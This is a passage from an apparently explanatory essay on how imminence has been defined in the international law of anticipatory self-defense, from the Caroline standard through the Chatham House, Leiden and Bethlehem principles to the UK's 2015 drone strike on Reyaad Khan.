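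Goldsmith was blunter in the private advice he gave Tony Blair, the prime minister, in March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion of Iraq. In paragraph 3, he accepted the use of force against an imminent attack if it is proportionate and is the only means of averting the attack. He allowed that imminence might depend on the circumstances, for example if the danger came from nuclear weapons or from terrorists whom a state was sheltering, but he said there had to be "some degree of imminence". He understood that Washington wanted a broader right to pre-empt future danger, not just imminent attacks. In his opinion, no such doctrine "exists or is recognised in international law".

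Goldsmith made the position public on April 21, 2004, when Lord Thomas of Gresford asked in the House of Lords whether the government accepted pre-emptive attack as part of self-defense. Goldsmith replied that international law permits force against an imminent attack but not a strike against "a threat that is more remote" (Hansard, 2004). He traced the right to the *Caroline* case and said that successive British governments had held this view. He also denied that Britain had ever justified the war in Iraq as pre-emptive self-defense.

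Yet Goldsmith left some room for a wider reading. He told the Lords that the concept of an imminent attack "will develop to meet new circumstances and new threats". He said states had to be able to act on evidence of further imminent attacks by terrorists, even without specific evidence of where an attack would take place or what form it would take. His position was still stricter than that of the White House, which had been willing to act without knowing the time or place of an attack, because he required evidence that the attack was imminent. But it left governments free to argue about how soon "imminent" is.

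### How the United Nations answered

Goldsmith ended his speech by quoting Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, who had said that denouncing unilateralism was not enough unless states also addressed the fears that made some of them "feel uniquely vulnerable". Annan had by then appointed a sixteen-member High-level Panel to study threats to peace and the use of force. The panel reported in December 2004.

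In paragraph 188 of the United Nations document, the panel accepted that a threatened state may use force if the attack is imminent, no other means would deflect it and the response is proportionate. It called this "long established international law" without addressing the dispute about the wording of Article 51. It wrote that the difficult case was a danger that was real but not imminent, such as a hostile state acquiring the ability to make nuclear weapons.

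Paragraph 189 gives the argument for acting early in such a case. The harm might be too great to risk waiting, and an earlier strike might do less damage, for example by destroying a reactor before its destruction would spread radioactive fallout. Israel had raised that concern to defend its bombing of Osirak. The panel replied in paragraph 190 that a government with good arguments and evidence should take them to the Security Council, which can authorize preventive force. If the Council refused, there would "by definition" be time for persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment. In paragraph 191, the panel added that one state could not have a right to preventive force unless every state had it, because "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." In paragraph 192, it opposed both rewriting and reinterpreting Article 51.

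The panel's claim that there is time to negotiate holds for a threat that everyone knows to be distant, but the White House was worried about attacks that nobody would see coming. A government that does not know whether the weapon exists cannot be sure it has time to negotiate. The panel's point about allowing everyone to act is much harder to answer, because a rule based on each state's own fears would also permit its enemies to strike first. The United States could consistently claim a wide right of preventive self-defense only if it granted the same right to Iran and North Korea.

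The panel admitted in paragraph 197 that the Security Council's decisions had often been inconsistent and unpersuasive, but it wanted states to reform the Council instead of bypassing it. In paragraph 207, it proposed five criteria for any decision to use force: how serious the threat is, whether the purpose is proper, whether force is the last resort, whether the means are proportional, and whether acting would probably do less harm than not acting. The criteria were guidelines for judging whether force was legitimate, and meeting them would not have given a state the right to act without the Council.

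In a statement published by the United Nations, Annan welcomed this approach and agreed that some threats "could become actual with little or no warning". He therefore accepted part of the White House's description of the danger but rejected its remedy. He repeated the panel's division of responsibility in his March 2005 report, *In Larger Freedom*, whose passages on force appear in *Excerpt of Kofi Annan's Report on UN Reform* (2005). In paragraph 124, he wrote that Article 51 fully covers imminent threats, and in paragraph 125 he left "latent" threats to the Security Council, which may use force preventively. In paragraph 126, he asked the Council to adopt a resolution on when to authorize force, with criteria much like the panel's.

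Annan's view carried weight, but a Secretary-General cannot reinterpret the Charter for its members. The members replied on September 16, 2005, when more than 150 heads of state and government adopted the World Summit Outcome. Paragraph 79 of the UN General Assembly's *Resolution adopted by the General Assembly* reaffirms that the Charter's provisions are "sufficient to address the full range of threats to international peace and security". The paragraphs on force, 77 to 80, do not mention imminence or the five criteria, and they leave Article 51 unchanged.

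Kirgis (2005), in *International Law Aspects of the 2005 World Summit Outcome Document*, read paragraph 79 of the Outcome mainly as a statement that the UN did not need to amend the Charter to deal with dangers such as terrorism. He thought the leaders had "possibly, but not clearly" also meant to reject force outside the exceptions the Charter expressly recognizes. Both governments that accepted anticipatory self-defense and members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing states that opposed any reinterpretation of Article 51, could sign this text. The Outcome therefore gives the Bush doctrine no support, but it does not show that states agreed on what Article 51 permits.

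### What later American strategies kept

The Bush administration maintained its position in a second strategy, released on March 16, 2006, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2006). On page 23 of that year's *National Security Strategy*, the White House stated a strong preference for diplomacy but did not rule out force before an attack, again "even if uncertainty remains" about the time and place. It added that the place of preemption in American strategy "remains the same". In 2002 the White House had wanted to adapt the concept of imminent threat, but it now claimed to be acting "under long-standing principles of self defense", implying that the wider right had already existed. *Pre-emptive War and US Foreign Policy*, from the British defense institute RUSI, judged that the new document "further institutionalizes" pre-emption.

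On the same page, the White House admitted that the prewar estimates of Iraq's weapons stockpiles were wrong. CBS News' *Bush Reaffirms Strike-First Policy* quoted Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, as conceding that "We need better intelligence". But the White House argued that hidden programs will always leave some uncertainty, and it blamed Saddam Hussein for refusing to remove the doubts he had created. This nearly reverses Webster's burden of proof, because the White House in effect expected the target to prove that it was harmless. Iraq shows the danger of that expectation, because its government could not hand over stockpiles it did not have.

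President Barack Obama's first strategy, in 2010, dropped the language of preemption. It promised to exhaust other options before war whenever possible, although it reserved the right to act alone.

The Trump White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) does not restore the 2002 doctrine or redefine imminence. It declares a "predisposition to non-interventionism" that should set "a high bar" for a justified intervention, but adds that the United States cannot follow this rigidly. It also lists the American strikes of June 2025 as a success that "significantly degraded Iran's nuclear program", and offers no legal argument for them. In Baer and Acton (2026), James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, finds the strategy largely coherent if one ignores its claims of non-interventionism. To him, the American seizure of Venezuela's president,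 Nicolás Maduro, appears to mark the start of its implementation.

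## How did the Chatham House and Leiden principles define imminence?

In September 2005, world leaders reaffirmed the UN Charter but did not say when a state may use force in self-defense. The following month Chatham House, a research institute in London, published an attempt by British experts to state the rules. In 2010, another group, working from Leiden in the Netherlands, did the same for self-defense against terrorist attacks. Both groups accepted anticipatory self-defense and rejected preventive self-defense. They judged imminence both by how soon an attack would come and by whether the defender could still stop it later.

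### The Chatham House Principles

Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a former deputy legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, compiled the Chatham House text. The institute sent seven questions to a small group of lawyers and international relations scholars in Britain, wrote a paper based on their answers, discussed it with them at a meeting and drafted seven principles. *Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States* (Wilmshurst, 2005) contains both the principles and the answers.

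The thirteen participants included Sir Michael Wood, then the Foreign Office's Legal Adviser, and Sir Franklin Berman, who had held that post before. Wilmshurst warned that the principles did not necessarily represent every participant's views, and some of their answers differed widely. Colin Warbrick, a law professor at Durham, wanted to drop imminence altogether and ask only when an armed attack has occurred. James Gow, a scholar of international security, thought that an American strike to keep Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons would be self-defense, because waiting would leave it too late to act.

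Principle 4 of the Chatham House Principles allows force against a threatened attack only if the attack is imminent, meaning that waiting any longer would result in the state's "inability" to defend itself effectively. In judging this, a government may consider how grave the attack would be, what the attacker is capable of and whether the attack is likely to come without warning. The commentary adds the defender's geography and the attacker's past record. Wilmshurst wrote that under modern conditions imminence "cannot be construed by reference to a temporal criterion only".

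On this approach, one attack can be imminent while another that is equally far off is not. Suppose a column of tanks is a week from the border, and a team with a biological weapon also plans to strike in a week. The defender can watch the tanks, mobilize and call the Security Council, but no one will know where the team is after tonight. The team's attack could therefore be imminent even though the tank attack is not.

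The government that wants to strike makes the initial judgment, but it must do so in good faith and on grounds that others can assess objectively. It should publish its evidence where it reasonably can. Wilmshurst accepted that some evidence has to stay secret, or consists of many small pieces that are hard to present. But she thought more far-reaching and irreversible actions needed stronger justification, and she wanted governments to have proper procedures for checking intelligence. Another participant, the London law professor Philippe Sands, wrote that the run-up to the Iraq war had undermined the credibility of British intelligence assessments.

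This standard gives governments more leeway than the "strict and objective" one that the International Court of Justice applied to necessity in *Oil Platforms*. Wilmshurst cited that ruling but added that in practice a government can judge necessity only on the facts available at the time.

The Principles are firmer about "threats which have not yet crystallized". Wilmshurst wrote that a right to strike at these "has no basis in international law", because nobody could ever decide afterward whether a strike on a threat that had not taken shape was lawful. Even when an imminent attack is stopped, it leaves orders, weapons and preparations that a court can examine, whereas a threat that might emerge in ten years does not. In Wilmshurst's example, a state might lawfully disrupt a terrorist act that a group is already preparing abroad, but it may not attack a person who might contemplate one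 someday.

### Where the delay test came from

The test based on delay comes almost word for word from the answer of Vaughan Lowe, a professor of international law at Oxford. But Lowe first required evidence that someone had planned an attack, had begun to prepare it and intended to carry it out, and only then asked whether further delay would probably leave the state unable to defend itself effectively. Principle 4 includes the question about delay without the other three conditions. Principle 2 partly fills this gap by requiring an attacker with both the intention and the capability to attack, but none of the seven principles expressly requires that preparations have begun.

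Daniel Bethlehem, then director of an international law center at Cambridge, made the remark that imminence is not only about time. He compared an imminent attack to the crime of attempt, which is complete once the offender has taken the last or critical preparatory step. For weapons of mass destruction, he wanted to go beyond imminence and ask whether a catastrophic attack was reasonably foreseeable, but Wilmshurst did not adopt that proposal.

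Other passages came from people who wanted a narrower rule. Berman thought imminence should keep its ordinary meaning, and he supplied much of the language on evidence and on the flaw in preventive self-defense. Gerry Simpson, of the London School of Economics, used the phrase "irreversible emergency" to sum up the Caroline standard while arguing against American efforts to enlarge it. In the published commentary, that phrase comes right after Bethlehem's point about considering more than time. The text therefore combines the words of people who disagreed, which helps explain why later readers could draw different rules from it.

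### The Leiden recommendations

The Leiden text grew out of a conference that Leiden University held in April 2007 with support from the Dutch Foreign Ministry. About thirty experts, taking part in a personal capacity, then worked in three groups, and their recommendations went to the Dutch foreign minister, Maxime Verhagen, on April 1, 2010. Schrijver and van den Herik (2010) explain in *Leiden Policy Recommendations on Counter-terrorism and International Law* that each expert endorsed only their own group's recommendations, so only six experts endorsed the part on the use of force. Wood and Andrea Bianchi chaired that group, and the other members were Wilmshurst, Steven Ratner, Christian Tams and Claus Kress.

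Paragraph 46 of the Leiden principles defines imminence by the attack's "immediacy", nature and gravity. A state needs "a reasonable and objective basis for concluding that an attack will be launched", with allowance for terrorists' reliance on surprise. As in the Chatham House principles, a state may use force only when it expects that delay would leave it unable to avert the attack effectively.

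Both texts allow self-defense against armed groups that do not act for any state, but only if the attack is large-scale. The Leiden principles let a state count a series of attacks by the same group from the same territory toward that scale. Both texts also require the defender to leave the matter to the country where the group is based, unless that country is unable or unwilling to deal with it. As a result, both reserve force against a group's future attack for "the most compelling emergency". They make it harder to strike first at an armed group than at a hostile state because the country whose territory the defender would bomb may have done nothing wrong.

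The Leiden experts put more weight than Wilmshurst had on explaining a strike in public. In paragraph 48 they wrote that "the facts do not speak for themselves", so a government should describe the threat and why it must act early as fully as it can. Other states may ask for more evidence. They also thought a government should normally go to the Security Council before using force against terrorists, unless there is no time or the Council is plainly unable to act. They urged states to comment promptly and openly on the legality of one another's strikes, which would leave lawyers less silence to interpret after incidents like Israel's 2007 bombing of the Syrian reactor.

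| | Chatham House Principles | Leiden recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One consideration among several; force only if further delay would leave the state unable to defend itself | Immediacy, together with nature and gravity; the same test of delay |
| Evidence | Proper factual basis, assessed in good faith and made public where reasonable | Reasonable and objective basis for expecting an attack; a public explanation, as full as possible |
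| Alternatives | No practical alternative likely to be effective | Law enforcement, action by the host country and normally the Security Council come first |
| Preventive force | Unlawful for a state acting alone; the Council may act on latent threats | Lawful only if the Council authorizes it |

### How restrictive the texts are

The two texts are restrictive on preventive force, as their reputation suggests, but looser on timing. Suppose a hostile government is building a weapons plant inside a mountain. In two months the plant will be too deep for its neighbor's bombs to reach, but the first weapon is three years away. A lawyer for the neighbor could quote the test of delay and argue that the attack is already imminent, since the neighbor could no longer stop it after two months. This reading, known as the last window of opportunity, treats an attack as imminent when waiting would deprive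 the defender of its last effective chance to stop it, however far off the attack is.

In the Chatham House commentary, Wilmshurst wrote that "necessity will determine imminence" and that a state must be able to act "before it is too late". The commentary lets a government consider that an enemy has only the components of a weapon of mass destruction, how hard it is to read the enemy's intentions, and how catastrophic a mistake would be.

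But the lawyer would have to ignore much of the rest of the principles, which Wilmshurst asked readers to read together. Principle 4 allows force *only* when delay would leave the state defenseless, so losing the last chance to act is a necessary condition for using force, and the lawyer treats it as a sufficient one. Principle 2 also requires "an actual threat of an attack", and the commentary to Principle 1 rules out force "to prevent a threat emerging". Owning weapons of mass destruction without hostile intent does not justify an attack either. The government with the mountain plant has no weapon and may never decide to use one, so bombing the plant would not meet the Chatham House standard. It would fall short of the Leiden standard more clearly, because the neighbor could not conclude that an attack "will be launched".

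The wider reading is therefore wrong, but it is an easy mistake because neither the Chatham House Principles nor the Leiden Policy Recommendations set a limit on how far off an attack may be. Once a government has persuaded itself that an enemy intends to attack someday, it mainly has to argue that waiting would leave it unable to defend itself effectively.

O'Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, is less worried. O'Meara uses the term "contextual imminence" for any approach that weighs circumstances besides time, and argues that it amounts to the old requirement of necessity. Force would still have to be the only reasonable way to counter a "positively identified future armed attack", which would exclude merely latent dangers. Unless someone outside the government can check whether it has identified an attack, that limit depends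 on the government's honesty and competence.

### Where other experts stood

*Present Problems of the Use of Armed Force in International Law* (2007), a resolution adopted in Santiago by the Institut de Droit International, a society of international lawyers, recognizes a right of self-defense against an "actual or manifestly imminent armed attack". The word "manifestly" suggests that the danger must be plain to others as well as to the defender. The resolution sets no test based on delay and lists no circumstances to weigh. It finds no legal basis for preventive self-defense and leaves a mere threat of attack to the Security Council. It is also more cautious about armed groups than the Chatham House and Leiden principles. It accepts that Article 51 applies to their attacks "as a matter of principle", but gives only preliminary answers on when a state may strike back and does not adopt the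 "unable or unwilling" condition.

The International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018) came from a much larger committee of 38 members. The committee saw "increasing support" for a right to act against "manifestly imminent attacks, narrowly construed", but no clear majority for or against it. They wrote only that "there may be reason to accept" force against a specific imminent attack if "objectively verifiable indicators" show that it is coming. They did not define "imminent". Lubell and Wood, in *The ILA's 2018 report on aggression and the use of force*, list anticipatory self-defense among the issues on which the committee described a debate without reaching a firm conclusion.

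These texts are not independent, because Wood and Wilmshurst took part in the Chatham House project, the Leiden group and the International Law Association's committee, which Wood chaired. The committee cited the Chatham House Principles and four of the answers published with them, including Wood's own, as evidence of increasing support. The experts' agreement that preventive force is unlawful is still good evidence, because most other scholars and states share that view. Their agreement on the test of delay is weaker evidence, because it comes from two texts that share two authors, and neither the 2007 resolution nor the 2018 discussion of anticipatory self-defense repeats that test.

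### What legal weight the texts carry

None of these texts binds any state. The statute of the International Court of Justice treats the writings of leading scholars as a "subsidiary means" of determining the law. Lubell and Wood acknowledge that the International Law Association has no formal authority to declare the law, although they expect its report to carry weight. Wilmshurst offered the Chatham House Principles for comment and said the group might refine them. Wilmshurst and Wood (2013), in *Self-Defense Against Nonstate Actors*, deny that the Leiden recommendations on self-defense were about how the law should develop, although the text's title suggests a proposal for new rules.

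Such writings are more persuasive when they reflect a wide range of legal opinion, and these two groups represented a narrow one. The Chatham House participants all worked in Britain, and the six Leiden experts came from Britain, Germany, Italy and the United States. Neither set of principles is therefore good evidence of the Non-Aligned Movement's views.

The texts matter mainly for their influence on government lawyers. Wood was still advising the British government when he contributed to the Chatham House project, and officials from the Dutch foreign and defense ministries and the US State Department observed the last Leiden meetings. In 2012 Bethlehem published his own principles, with a longer list of circumstances that bear on imminence, and the United States, Britain and Australia later adopted that list.

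## What did the Bethlehem principles change, and why were they criticized?

In October 2012 the *American Journal of International Law* published sixteen principles by Sir Daniel Bethlehem on when a state may use force in self-defense against an armed group abroad. Bethlehem had contributed to the Chatham House project as an academic and then served as the British Foreign Office's Legal Adviser from 2006 to 2011. Under his eighth principle, imminence depends on several factors, of which time is only one. The journal published seven replies in 2013, most of them critical, but the United States, Britain and Australia still adopted the factors.

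### Where the principles came from

Bethlehem, in *Principles Relevant to the Scope of a State's Right of Self-Defense*, complained of "little intersection between the academic debate and the operational realities". Scholars argued about doctrine, courts seldom advanced the argument, and officials facing a terrorist threat had no clear principles to apply. Deeks (2013), in *Readings*, called the article an important piece that identified a gap between legal scholarship and what states need and do.

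Bethlehem hoped his principles would attract broad agreement and would both describe and shape what states do. He published them under his own name, said they did not represent any state's settled view, and denied that he meant them to enable the use of force. He also asked readers to imagine a state with opposing interests relying on the same principles, because a legal rule must not serve only one state or a small group.

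Some of Bethlehem's sources were public. He quoted Goldsmith's 2004 statement to the House of Lords at length and cited speeches by Obama administration officials. He also cited reports by the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, which had recommended reconsidering the notion of imminence in light of new threats. Wilmshurst and Wood thought he should instead have cited the Foreign Secretary's careful responses to the committee. In 2004 the Foreign Secretary had essentially repeated Goldsmith's position. Wilmshurst and Wood had a point, because the Foreign Secretary, unlike a parliamentary committee, speaks for Britain in international law.

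Bethlehem also drew on detailed private discussions with legal advisers from the foreign ministries, defense ministries and armed forces of states with "operational experience". Wilmshurst and Wood quote John Bellinger, the State Department's Legal Adviser under President Bush, describing such talks. Bellinger began discussions with European Union countries in 2006 to understand each side's concerns rather than to reach a consensus. In 2007 he started another dialogue at West Point, the US military academy, with a smaller group of countries that faced serious terrorist threats and took part in military operations abroad. That group had met six times by October 2010.

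Bethlehem gave discussions among government lawyers "particular weight" to the extent that they inform what states do and consider lawful, and so help form customary law. But outsiders cannot check who agreed to what at a closed meeting, and a government may be unwilling to repeat in public what its lawyer said there.

### Principle 8, factor by factor

Most of the sixteen principles deal with matters other than timing. Principle 1 gives states a right of self-defense against armed groups. Bethlehem considered this right "reasonably clear and accepted", but Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, still finds several competing approaches to it. Principles 2 and 3 require force to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Principles 4 to 7 let a government treat a series of attacks as one and set out whom it may strike. Principles 9 to 13 concern the country where the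 group is based and would sometimes allow force there without that country's consent. The last three preserve the UN Charter, other rights of self-defense and any applicable legal excuse.

Principle 8 tells a government to judge imminence by "all relevant circumstances", and it names five.

The first factor listed in Principle 8 is the nature and immediacy of the threat. Immediacy is what imminence ordinarily means, but the principle sets no limit on how far off the attack may be. A government can offset a weak case on timing with a strong case on the other factors.

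The next factor is the *probability of an attack*, again with no minimum. A government would weigh it alongside the *likely scale of the attack* and the harm the attack would do if nobody intervened, which resembles the expected-harm reasoning of the 2002 American strategy. Bethlehem guarded against this with a footnote requiring a "reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that an attack is imminent, which means that credible information must support the conclusion with "a high degree of confidence". The footnote helps, but it leaves open how probable an attack must be, because a government can be highly confident that the chance of an attack is 20 percent.

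A government may also consider whether the attack would be part of a *concerted pattern of continuing armed activity*. If a group has bombed three embassies in two years, a plan to bomb a fourth is more credible. Under Principle 4, such a series also counts as an "armed attack" in itself. This is close to the accumulation-of-events argument, which holds that several smaller attacks can add up to one that the victim may still respond to. Of all the factors, the pattern of past attacks has the least to do with timing. For a group like al-Qaeda, it would favor a finding of imminence every day for years, whether or not anyone was preparing an attack that week.

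The last factor is the likelihood of *other opportunities* to act effectively with less harm to bystanders. It favors waiting if a better chance is likely to come, and striking now if not. For example, if a bomb maker drives alone into the desert every Friday, a government should not destroy the apartment block where he sleeps.

The last sentence of Principle 8 allows a government to find an attack imminent without specific evidence of where it will take place or of its precise nature. Bethlehem took this almost word for word from Goldsmith. Unlike the 2002 American strategy, the sentence does not cover uncertainty about the time. The difference is smaller than it looks, because immediacy is only one of the factors and a government that does not know when an attack will come can rely on the others.

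Another footnote defines "threatening" an attack, a term Bethlehem used elsewhere in the principles. The conduct must be capable of completion, and the people involved must intend to complete it. A group that only fantasizes about an attack would therefore not be threatening one. Together, the footnotes make the principles noticeably stricter than the list of factors quoted alone.

### One planned attack under three tests

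Suppose a group abroad is planning to bomb a railway station. A government knows that the group has recruited bombers and bought explosives, but not when the attack will happen. The group's leader will stay at a known house until Sunday and then disappear. The local authorities cannot arrest him.

The Caroline standard, read literally, bars the strike, because the government has several days to deliberate and the attack could be months away. But Webster's word "instant" describes the need to act, and the need to strike this man by Sunday arguably qualifies. Oakley (2020), a US Army lawyer, reads the standard as essentially a test of necessity, in which imminence is important but not decisive. On that reading, the government might meet the standard if it really had "no choice of means".

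Under the Chatham House Principles, the government may strike only if waiting would leave it unable to defend itself effectively. If it loses track of the leader but the police know who the bombers are and can arrest them at the border, it can still stop the bombing next month, so it is not permitted to strike. If only the leader knows who and where the bombers are, Sunday may be its last chance to prevent the attack. The commentary, in a passage that *JUSTICE* reproduces, treats imminence as an aspect of necessity because there must be no time left for measures short of force. The government would therefore have to explain why months of police work could not succeed.

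The government can make its case most easily under Principle 8. The preparations make an attack probable, a crowded station makes it grave, and the government expects no later opportunity to strike the leader. If the group has attacked before, that pattern counts too. Only immediacy is doubtful, and its absence would not rule out a finding of imminence. The government must still satisfy Principle 2, which allows force only when "no other effective means are reasonably available", so the possibility of arresting the bombers matters here as well. But here it limits the use of force after the government has found an attack imminent, whereas for Chatham House it helps decide whether the attack is imminent.

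The example shows that a "last window of opportunity" could mean the last chance to stop an attack or the last chance to hit a person. Michael Schmitt, an American military lawyer whose 2002 paper on counterterrorism Bethlehem later cited, meant the last possible chance to stop an attack that was almost certain to occur. That test is demanding even if the attack is some way off. But a leader in hiding may vanish after any sighting. If the risk of losing sight of him is enough, every sighting makes his group's next attack "imminent", and the imminence requirement no longer limits when a state may strike him.

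### Whose law was it?

Several replies concerned how Bethlehem had arrived at his principles. Glennon (2013), in *Law, Power, and Principles*, accused him of replacing "the practice of all" with what powerful states believe the law to be. Bethlehem had drawn on speeches in Washington and London and on talks with governments that often use force, and had left out weaker states, including those where the strikes take place. He had also treated the disagreement as one among scholars, whereas Glennon thought states themselves were divided.

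Glennon supported this argument with examples of governments that had protested. Pakistan called American drone strikes illegal and denounced the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Eritrea urged the UN to act after Ethiopia attacked its territory in 2012, and Ecuador's president objected when Colombian forces killed a rebel leader in Ecuador in 2008. The International Court of Justice held in 1969 that practice must be "both extensive and virtually uniform" to create a new custom, and state practice here plainly did not meet that standard. The protests are weaker evidence about imminence, though, because these governments were objecting to violations of their territory and would have done so even if the strikes had prevented an imminent attack.

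Bethlehem had tried to head off this objection by noting that Colombia, Kenya and Turkey had faced the same problem as Western states. These examples make the group of states slightly broader, but all three governments were also fighting armed groups, and Colombia's raid was one of those Glennon listed.

Rona and Wala (2013), lawyers at the advocacy group Human Rights First, objected in *No Thank You to a Radical Rewrite of the Jus ad Bellum* that Bethlehem had blended the law as it is with the law as he wanted it to be. (*Jus ad bellum* is the law on when a state may resort to force.) Bethlehem's wording supports them, since he offered principles that "apply, or ought to apply" without saying which already did. Glennon added that by including Principles 14 and 15, which leave the UN Charter and other rights of self-defense unaffected, Bethlehem seemed to concede that the other principles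 might conflict with existing law.

The criticism from Wilmshurst and Wood carried particular weight because both had worked on the Chatham House and Leiden texts. They found the Bethlehem principles further from existing law than those earlier texts. Principle 3, for example, measures proportionality against "the threat that is faced". The International Court of Justice measures it against the armed attack, and the Chatham House text against the need to avert or end the attack. A government can describe a threat as broadly as it likes, so a response "proportionate" to it may be very large. Wilmshurst and Wood also cited the Bellman in Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark*, known for insisting that "What I tell you three times is true". The reference was apt because officials had been repeating the principles to one another in private.

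Other critics saw no need for new principles. O'Connell (2013) argued in *Dangerous Departures* that international law already has clear rules on force against armed groups, citing a line of International Court of Justice judgments and the 2005 World Summit Outcome. She also objected that Bethlehem had reduced necessity to last resort, when force must also be able to achieve its defensive purpose. She doubted that drone strikes do much to suppress terrorism in the long run. By this argument, killing the leader in the railway example could be unlawful even as a last resort if the group would replace him and carry on.

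Mahmoud Hmoud, a Jordanian member of the UN's International Law Commission, which helps codify international law, also asked whether new principles were necessary. He relied on the established distinction between a state's responsibility for an armed group's attacks and the victim's right of self-defense. Under that distinction, a government need not prove that another state was behind an attack before asking whether it may defend itself against the group.

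### Imminence, targets and territory

Rona and Wala understood "imminent" in its common sense, which requires a close connection in time between the threat and the harm. That would rule out the strike on the leader unless the government had evidence that the bombing was near. They also objected to Principles 6 and 7, which allow force against people who provide essential material support for attacks. In 2010 the US Supreme Court had held that human rights advocacy coordinated with a designated terrorist organization could count as unlawful material support. Bethlehem's category is narrower, because the support must be so essential that the person providing it takes a direct part in the attacks. He also required a "strong" basis for that conclusion. But the government that wants to strike would decide who meets the description.

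These critics feared that governments would use the law on going to war to avoid the rules on killing individuals. Human rights law protects the right to life even when the suspect is a terrorist, and UN standards allow police to kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. Bethlehem (2013), in *Principles of Self-Defense*, answered that nothing in his principles would automatically exclude human rights law. A strike could therefore satisfy all sixteen principles and still violate someone's right to life. He had said something similar about the laws of war in his original article, which addressed only the decision to use force.

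Akande and Liefländer were less hostile in *Clarifying Necessity, Imminence, and Proportionality in the Law of Self-Defense* (2013). They found the exact content of all three conditions somewhat unclear and reviewed the questions Bethlehem had left open. They thought lawyers should treat the Court's "strict and objective" standard of necessity with some skepticism, because states are more flexible in practice.

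They also cited a 1997 judgment about a dam project on the Danube, in which the International Court of Justice discussed the word "imminent" outside the law of self-defense. Hungary had invoked a "state of necessity", which can excuse a state that breaks an obligation in order to escape a grave peril. The Court said that imminence meant immediacy or proximity and went well beyond mere possibility, but that a long-term peril might still be imminent if its arrival was certain and inevitable. This gives some support to the view that imminence is not only about time, but it also suggests that a government should need more certainty the further off the danger is. Principle 8 has no such rule, so a distant attack that is only likely could meet Bethlehem's test even though it would fail the Court's.

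In *The Nonconsenting Innocent State*, Tladi (2013) criticized Principle 12 and left imminence aside. Principle 12 would let a state strike a group inside a country that has not consented to the strike and is not responsible for the group's attacks.

In a brief reply, Bethlehem conceded little to his critics and left the factors in Principle 8 unchanged. He wrote that he disagreed with much of what they had said but was pleased that the debate was now public. To defend a wider view, he cited several studies of recent state practice and an article by William Taft, the Bush administration's former State Department Legal Adviser, on the *Oil Platforms* judgment.

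### How governments used the factors

American officials argued for a looser reading of imminence before Bethlehem published his principles. In September 2011 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said in a speech at Harvard Law School that a "more flexible understanding" of imminence might be appropriate for terrorist groups, which do not mass troops on a border. In March 2012 Attorney General Eric Holder said that, in judging whether an individual posed an imminent threat, the government considered the "window of opportunity to act", the harm to civilians if it missed that window, and the likelihood of preventing future disastrous attacks. Holder was discussing the killing of American citizens who were senior al-Qaeda leaders, so the window he meant was the chance to strike a particular person.

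A Justice Department white paper from late 2011, leaked in February 2013, did not require clear evidence that a specific attack would take place in the immediate future. Rona and Wala objected that it had dropped any requirement of a close connection in time between threat and harm. Principle 8 is more careful because it lists immediacy as a factor and requires an objective basis for concluding that an attack is imminent. Still, Bethlehem had cited the Brennan and Holder speeches as evidence of the private debate, so when the United States later adopted his list, it was partly adopting views its own officials had already expressed.

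That adoption came in April 2016, when Brian Egan, the State Department's Legal Adviser, told the American Society of International Law that the United States considered "a variety of factors, including those identified by Sir Daniel Bethlehem". Lawfare published the text in *State Department Legal Adviser Brian Egan's Speech at ASIL*. Egan listed all five factors and repeated the sentence about missing details nearly word for word. He kept the requirement of a reasonable and objective basis but left out the footnote that explains it as a high degree of confidence. By saying "including", he left the United States free to consider other factors.

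Egan also confined the test to the first use of force against a particular armed group. Once a state has lawfully begun to defend itself against the group, he said, it need not reassess imminence before every later strike, as long as hostilities have not ended. The Obama administration still required imminence for certain counterterrorism operations, but as a matter of policy. In December 2016 the White House repeated the factors in a public report on the legal and policy frameworks for American military operations.

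Britain endorsed the same factors in January 2017, and George Brandis, Australia's Attorney-General, followed in April with a speech at the University of Queensland. His last-window test also lets a state act when it would otherwise lose its last opportunity to defend itself effectively, but only if the attacker is *clearly committed* to launching an armed attack, a condition that Principle 8 lacks. In the railway example, the recruits and explosives would help to show that commitment, but the leader's hostile sermons would not be enough. This test is closer to Vaughan Lowe's 2005 proposal to Chatham House than to a free weighing of factors.

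Bethlehem wrote all sixteen principles for attacks by armed groups. Principle 15 leaves open whatever right of self-defense a state has in other circumstances, so the principles neither permit nor forbid a first strike on another state's army or weapons factories. Some of the reasons for a flexible test are weaker against a state. A government has a territory, a chain of command and diplomatic channels, and it usually has more to lose from retaliation than a terrorist cell does. A lawyer who applies Principle 8 to a hostile state therefore needs a separate argument.

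## How did the United Kingdom justify killing Reyaad Khan in 2015?

On August 21, 2015, a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old member of the Islamic State group (ISIL) from Cardiff, as he rode in a vehicle near Raqqa in Syria. Two other ISIL members, one of them also British, died with him. The government said it was defending Britain against imminent attacks that Khan was directing. A parliamentary committee that reviewed the secret evidence against him later accepted that he was dangerous. The intelligence it described showed a series of plots that the authorities had already stopped and gave good reason to fear that they would miss the next one, but it did not show that a particular attack was about to happen.

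### Two accounts on the same day

Parliament had not approved British strikes in Syria. In 2013 the House of Commons voted against attacking the Syrian government's forces. In 2014 it approved strikes on ISIL in Iraq but required a separate vote before any strikes in Syria.

Prime Minister David Cameron announced Khan's death to the Commons on September 7. Hansard's *Syria* (2015) records that he accused Khan and another Briton, Junaid Hussain, of recruiting sympathizers and directing attacks on Britain, including plots against "high-profile public commemorations" that summer. He said the security services had stopped at least six attempted attacks in twelve months. Cameron argued that Britain had no other way to stop Khan, because that part of Syria had no government to work with, Britain had no troops there to detain him, and nothing suggested he would ever leave. He called the strike a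 "new departure" and said he would order another if he had to.

In his statement, Cameron called the threat direct and "clear, credible and specific", but he never called it imminent. Harriet Harman, then acting leader of the opposition, asked whether Khan posed an ongoing threat or was plotting a specific act. Cameron answered that nobody in Raqqa could have arrested Khan, which explains why Britain used force but not when it expected an attack.

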